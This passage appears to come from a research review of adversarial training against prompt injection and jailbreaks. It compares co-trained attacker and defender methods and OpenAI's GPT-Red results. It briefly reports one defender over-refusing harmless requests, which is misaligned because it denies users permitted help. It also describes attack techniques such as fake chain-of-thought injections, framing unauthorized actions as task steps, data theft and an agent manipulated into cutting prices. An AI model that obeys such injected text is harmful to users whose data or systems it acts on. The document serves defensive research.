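AdvGame did better on DAN and WildJailbreak with a 7B attacker than AdvGRPO did with a 14B one, so attacker size can't have been the only thing limiting AdvGRPO's results. But AdvGame's defender refused almost one in five harmless XSTest requests, and some of its robustness may come from refusing more often. The Self-RedTeam figures come from AdvGame's developers, but Liu and colleagues report 22.2% on DAN for their own Qwen2.5-7B defender, which would put Self-RedTeam ahead of AdvGRPO on that benchmark.

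An attacker can also be too weak to be useful, especially at the start. AdvGRPO normally trains the attacker alone before training it together with the defender. Without this step, the defender learned to block the weak attacks faster than the attacker could find better ones. The average attack success rate against the finished defender rose from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak and from 22.9% to 29.4% on DAN, although the WildJailbreak results varied widely between runs.

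An attack that always works creates the opposite problem, because none of the defender's attempts is better than the others and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives more weight to tasks on which the defender's results vary. Its attacker uses six categories of attack and can write the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results. The paper reports that the defender became more robust and kept its general abilities, but the range of attacks and the weighting both changed, so their effects can't be separated.

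### Keeping earlier attackers

According to Hashmi and colleagues, ARLAS, a 2025 method for agents that use tools, guards against forgetting by training the agent against every earlier checkpoint of the attacker (a copy of the network saved partway through training). The method resembles fictitious play. Producing the extra opponents takes almost no extra computation because they are stages of the attacker's normal training.

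But twenty checkpoints of one attacker are likely to differ less than twenty independent attackers, especially if the independent ones have different base models or targets. Each checkpoint develops from the one before, so a strategy that the first never found may be missing from all of them. In Go, nine rounds of attackers from a single lineage all attacked rings of stones. A set of checkpoints does retain the early, more varied attacks that a successful attacker later abandons. Those attacks are also the weakest, so drawing checkpoints uniformly would have the same drawback as in fictitious play.

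Comparing ARLAS with training against only the latest checkpoint can therefore measure the benefit of keeping old attacks in training, but not the benefit of independent attackers, because each version uses checkpoints of a single attacker. The overall gain also appears small. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *SecPO* that ARLAS reports an improvement of only about 1% on AgentDojo, even against weak fixed attacks.

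CoER, which also co-trains an attacker and a defending agent, keeps past versions of both. Including old defenders should discourage the attacker from relying on a temporary quirk of the current defender. CoER also trains the defender on verified demonstrations, so a better result might come from those rather than from the past versions.

RETA trains an attacker against a frozen agent, records the attacks, and then trains the agent on that fixed archive, much as PIPETTE does. The archive keeps every recorded attack, but it can't contain attacks on weaknesses that appear only after the agent has changed.

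### The defender's training objective

Two defenders can train on the same attacks and end up with very different robustness, because their objectives use the attacks differently. Meta SecAlign, which did well against fixed attacks and badly against the adaptive search of Nasr and colleagues, learned from fixed injections with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). For each injected prompt, DPO makes a secure response $y_s$ more likely and an insecure response $y_i$ less likely, relative to the original model $\pi_0$. It does so by increasing the margin

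$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_s\mid x_{\text{inj}})}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x_{\text{inj}})}\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the defender and $\beta$ sets the strength of the comparison. The size of each update is proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$, so training moves on from an example once its margin is large.

Chen and colleagues argue that the original model's behavior on an injected prompt is a poor baseline. The original model tends to obey the injection, so a defender can get a large margin by being somewhat less likely to obey it. Their objective, SecPO, replaces $x_{\text{inj}}$ in the two denominators with the same prompt without the injection, so the defender has to match how the original model behaves when it isn't under attack.

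If an injection shifts the original model's log-odds toward the insecure response by 30 and $\beta$ is 0.1, SecPO's margin is 3 lower than DPO's for the same defender. When DPO's margin reaches 3, the factor that scales its updates has shrunk to about 0.05, while SecPO's margin is 0 and its factor is still 0.5. SecPO therefore puts about ten times as much weight on this example. The difference is greatest for the injections that shift the original model most.

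The team also replaced the fixed training injections with stronger ones. For each example, a commercial language model searched for a strong injection over 30 rounds. It proposed eight injections per round, and a judge scored the defender's responses. The defender trained on the best of the 240 injections.

When Qwen3.6-27B was trained with both changes, the search attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 8.8% of AgentDojo cases within 800 attempts, compared with 78.8% when the model was trained with Meta SecAlign's method. The next table separates the effects of the two changes on a test of instruction following, using three attacks that were absent from training. The genetic and TAP searches had 800 attempts per case. The third attack, a PISmith attacker trained afresh against each defender, had ten attempts.

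| Model | Attack | Fixed injections, DPO | Searched injections, DPO | Searched injections, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| | TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| | PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| | TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| | PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Changing the objective and strengthening the attacks both helped in every row. On Llama, stronger attacks accounted for most of the improvement. On Qwen, changing the objective lowered the genetic search's success rate by 48 points, and strengthening the attacks lowered it by 33. Researchers who changed only the attacks would have concluded that adversarial training left Qwen highly vulnerable.

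The Qwen model was trained on injections that the search had found against Llama rather than Qwen, so strong attacks can be useful for training even when they aren't tailored to the model being defended. Chen and colleagues also trained SecOPD, the defense that PIPETTE outperformed, on these injections and changed nothing else in its training data. The genetic search's success rate fell from 86.7% to 34.4%, and PISmith's from 9.0% to 0.4%. This is a cleaner test of attack quality than a comparison of two complete methods.

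All the injections found by search and used in training came from one search method, but the defenders also resisted two other search methods and a trained attacker. As with PGD for image classifiers, training against a single strong method gave protection against other attacks too. However, the method's instructions encouraged the attacker to propose diverse injections, and nobody compared it with several search methods using the same resources.

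The stronger training did little harm to ordinary performance. Qwen's average on six benchmarks was 88.9% before training and 89.1% afterward. On AgentDyn, where an agent has to change its plans in response to what it reads, the defended model completed 71.7% of tasks, the same as the original, though Meta SecAlign's version completed 76.7%. Training the Llama defender took 18 hours on 16 H200 chips, which was practical mostly because the search could work on many examples at once.

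On DTaP-Bench, a collection of 1,838 fixed injections in realistic tasks, 140 attacks still succeeded against the defended Qwen model. The injected text often presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 cases, the model also completed the user's task.

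## One general attacker trained against many defenders

A single attacker can also produce varied attacks if it adapts its approach to each target. OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest attempt so far to train such an attacker. Wallace and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much compute to train the attacker as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Unlike AlphaStar's league, which set several exploiters against a few main agents, GPT-Red's training sets one attacker against many defenders.

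### How GPT-Red trains

Most of the training scenarios came from OpenAI's large existing stock of ordinary tasks for training agents to browse the web, read email, call software functions and write code. The team turned a task into an attack scenario by choosing a point where untrusted material enters, such as a search result, and giving the attacker a goal, such as making the agent reveal simulated private data. Other scenarios covered images, jailbreaks and direct prompt injection, in which a message tries to override higher-priority instructions.

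Each round of training works as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a place to insert the attack and a goal.
2. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original content at the insertion point. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender and sees how the defender responded, often with the probabilities of the words and comments from judge models.
3. The attacker revises its attack until it is satisfied or runs out of time, then submits a final version. The earlier attempts don't count.
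4. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the threat model's rules, which earn nothing.
5. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the user's task. Both then learn from the result.

An attacker makes better use of a limited number of queries when it can learn from its failed attempts. In one test, an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it could see its earlier attempts than when it made the same number of independent attempts, especially with many queries. GPT-Red also learned to write small programs that test many versions of an attack at once.

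### Why varied defenders might produce varied attacks

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. With more defenders, the reward can favor variety. Suppose there are nine defenders, and three attacks that each work on a different three of them. An attacker that always uses the same attack succeeds a third of the time. One that first works out which defender it faces can succeed every time, so the reward favors learning all three attacks. But if a fourth attack beats all nine defenders, the attacker can use only that one, and the variety disappears. The defenders therefore need different weaknesses, and the attacker needs a way to tell the defenders apart.

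Wallace and colleagues tested this in an early run by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replaying each successful attack against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which the team takes as a sign that the attacker had found different strategies for different models. This is weaker evidence of variety than it may seem, because attacks that share a strategy can still fail to transfer if their wording is tuned to a particular model. The team also didn't report how well attacks transfer from an attacker trained against only one defender, so there is no baseline.

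Whether the defenders keep learning also seems to matter. When only the attacker learned, it became good mainly at beating the defender it trained against, did worse against other defenders, and was more likely to repeat itself. The team gives no figures for this, but it fits Tava's finding that attackers take longer to narrow their attacks when the defender is also learning.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does give figures. The team trained an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn. The attacker rewrites harmful requests as jailbreaks and is penalized when a new jailbreak resembles its earlier successes. The team then removed the penalty, the training of the defender and judge, or both. In the table, a diversity score near 0 means the attacks were nearly identical. The weaker target is Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B and the stronger is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

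| Who learns | Diversity penalty | Diversity score | Success, weaker target | Success, stronger target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| All three | No | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Attacker only | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker only | No | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Training the defender and judge did far more to keep the attacks varied than the penalty did, even though the diversity score uses the same similarity measures as the penalty. The attacker that repeated itself most did best against the weaker target but almost never beat the stronger one. The defender and judge always changed together in these tests, so we can't tell which one kept the attacks varied.

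In a separate test, Tan and colleagues compared an attacker trained against one defender with an attacker that also trained against other families of models, such as Llama and ChatGLM. The second attacker succeeded more often against all three models in the test. However, the test didn't measure the variety of the attacks, and all three models were built on Qwen or Llama, which the attacker had already trained against. Unlike GPT-Red's reward, theirs adds up one prompt's successes across all the targets, so it favors a prompt that works everywhere. GPT-Red faces one defender at a time and can probe it, which favors attacks tailored to that defender.

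Both teams measured how training against several defenders affects the attacker. Neither trained one defender on attacks from a single-target attacker and another on attacks from a multi-target attacker, then compared the two defenders.

### How GPT-5.6 did

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had finished its own training by then, so this stage resembles PIPETTE's single round more than co-training.

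Several of the tests use scenarios from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). OpenAI reports in its announcement of GPT-Red (2026) that, in a copy of that competition, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while the human competitors succeeded in 13%. The table shows how GPT-5.6 did in the main tests.

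| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Attacks and tasks kept out of training | Resisted more than 50% in every category, and up to 89% |
| GPT-Red attacking GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Attacks written by the human competitors | Resisted all of them |
| Fake-reasoning attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first test is demanding because the team trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, ranked by how often they worked, and tested it on the stronger half. The team also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and everything involving coding agents. A score of 50% to 89% means the training carried over to new attacks and tasks, but far from completely. Grading errors and ambiguous cases also keep some scores below 100%.

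In a fake-reasoning attack, the planted text imitates the defender's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while working. The defender may then treat the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion. An early version of GPT-Red found this kind of attack, which tended to appear late in training, after simpler attacks.

The perfect score against human attacks is limited evidence of robustness, because people wrote those attacks for earlier models and couldn't adjust them to GPT-5.6. The second test was harder because GPT-Red could adjust its attacks by querying GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6, so the test doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 would resist an attacker newly trained against it.

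### What else changed between the models

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several releases apart, so they differ in general ability and much of their other training as well as in exposure to GPT-Red. Some models in between also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of known prompt injections that each model resisted. "Connectors" are links to services such as email and calendars.

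| Model | Attacks through connectors | Attacks through search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

Almost all of the improvement on connectors came with GPT-5.2. The GPT-Red paper says OpenAI began using attacks from GPT-Red's precursors with GPT-5.2, but the company's announcement says it began with GPT-5.3. If the announcement is right, something else produced most of that improvement. On the harder attacks in the last column, the improvement is spread over several releases.

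There are two reasons to think that GPT-Red contributed a good deal to GPT-5.6's robustness. First, the model improved against prompt injections, which are what GPT-Red contributed to its training, but OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted multi-message jailbreaks only about as well as GPT-5.5 did. A general rise in ability would probably have helped with both. Second, the cheaper GPT-5.6 models did as well as the flagship, Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the success rates of indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the smallest.

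The cleanest evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model that never learned, the same model with the ability to query the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This supports training the attacker, but the experiment didn't test whether several independent attackers would have worked even better.

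### Can one attacker replace several?

Wallace and colleagues hope that one versatile attacker can replace many specialized ones, and there is a good case for this. A general attacker can apply what it learns from one task or defender to all the others, while separate attackers each have to learn the basics from scratch.

GPT-Red also did well on unfamiliar targets. In ten new data-theft tasks against a coding agent, an untrained GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the hard ones. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

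Self-play didn't seem to make the attacker forget how to beat older defenders, either. On a task about conflicting instructions, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. If that holds more widely, developers may have less need for methods like fictitious play, which keep old attackers in training.

The first argument against relying on one general attacker is that the team did little to measure variety. The claim that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse rests largely on the researchers' own reading of them. OpenAI's test sets also suggest that separate training runs find different attacks. Of the six sets of direct prompt injections, three came from attackers that had each specialized in one kind of attack, one from an attacker trained against ten strong defenders, one from a mix of many older runs and methods, and one from an online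 game played by people. OpenAI therefore used several attackers for testing, even if one could in principle have produced all these attacks.

A more serious worry is that the attacker and defender may share blind spots. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's own models. If GPT-5.5's training made it unlikely to produce a certain kind of attack, GPT-Red may never produce it either. GPT-5.6 then wouldn't train on that attack, and testing with GPT-Red wouldn't reveal the weakness. Five more attackers built from GPT-5.5 might all have the same gap. A shared origin can also be useful, since a model from the same family is probably good at imitating the defender's reasoning.

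Some gaps in training come from the scenarios rather than the attacker. GPT-Red always edits a single tool response or a limited set of files, so it never practices splitting an attack between an email and a web page. Adding more attackers under the same rules wouldn't fill that gap. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't cover.

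Results from outside attackers show how much a developer's own attacker can miss. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker on a sequence of harder models, and it broke 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna within ten attempts. GPT-Red's indirect attacks on Luna succeeded 2.94% of the time, and ten attempts at that average rate could break at most 29% of cases. The two tests used different cases, which may explain part of the gap. Yin's attacker had also trained against Luna, while GPT-Red had not. The result is good evidence for testing with a freshly trained attacker, but it doesn't show that the attacker used strategies that GPT-Red lacked.

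Jailbreak testing gives another reason for caution. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used several methods, including reinforcement learning, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without changes. The search took more than 700,000 GPU-hours. The UK government's AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the exact safety policy and the monitoring system's reasoning, which real attackers can't, so an ordinary attacker would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

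### What developers do now

OpenAI continued this approach with its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%. Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competition, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from its own collection. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

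The improvement was smaller in the outside test. Failures against GPT-Red fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21% of attempts, while the figure in Gray Swan's test fell by a factor of about three. The two tests used different scenarios and ways of counting, so they are hard to compare exactly. But if each of Gray Swan's attacks had succeeded only 0.21% of the time, at least one of 15 attempts would have succeeded in at most 3.2% of scenarios. The actual figure was higher, so Astra was more vulnerable in the outside test than in OpenAI's own.

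OpenAI now keeps some attackers out of training to use them for testing. In Astra's tests against fixed jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The attackers in the multi-message tests were also new to Astra, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those in its training. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also retests each model on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and runs new rounds with its latest attackers. Against cyber abuse, OpenAI supplements the model's training with classifiers that check for harmful content and a separate system that looks for misuse afterward.

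Anthropic also tests its models' resistance to prompt injection on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan and reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result on it so far. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's work on Gemini. Wallace and colleagues group this work with earlier projects that either prompted a model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few environments.

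### Dividing a budget

These results suggest that a developer's first priority should be one strong attacker that can query the defender and learn from its responses. A group of weak attackers can make a vulnerable model look safe, and training against them may do little to make the defender more robust. The results don't show what share of a budget to spend on each kind of testing.

The next priority is to widen the range of scenarios. If an attacker practices only on email and web pages, making it stronger won't prepare the defender for a poisoned code file. OpenAI's method of converting existing tasks helps here because a developer that trains agents already has the tasks. GPT-Red trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so OpenAI plans to add more of them.

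Independent attackers are probably most valuable when they have a different base model or search method, and when at least one of them stays out of training. A second attacker can also help a developer estimate how much the first one misses. Suppose the main attacker finds 40 distinct weaknesses and an independent one finds 30, with 20 in common. The main attacker found two thirds of the weaknesses that the other one found. If it finds two thirds of all weaknesses, the total is about

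$$\frac{40\times 30}{20}=60.$$

Together the two attackers found 50, so about ten remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by counting how many animals they catch twice. The method assumes the two searches are independent. If the attackers share blind spots, their findings overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimate too low. If the second attacker finds nothing new, the main attacker may be thorough, or both may be missing the same things.

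Human testers are the best check on this, because they can question the scenarios and rules as well as the attacks. They are too expensive to produce training data in bulk, so it makes sense to have them look for new kinds of attack and leave the variations to a model. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red follows examples and general guidance about strategy well, so a developer could give it a new attack that a person found and have it produce many versions for the next round of training.
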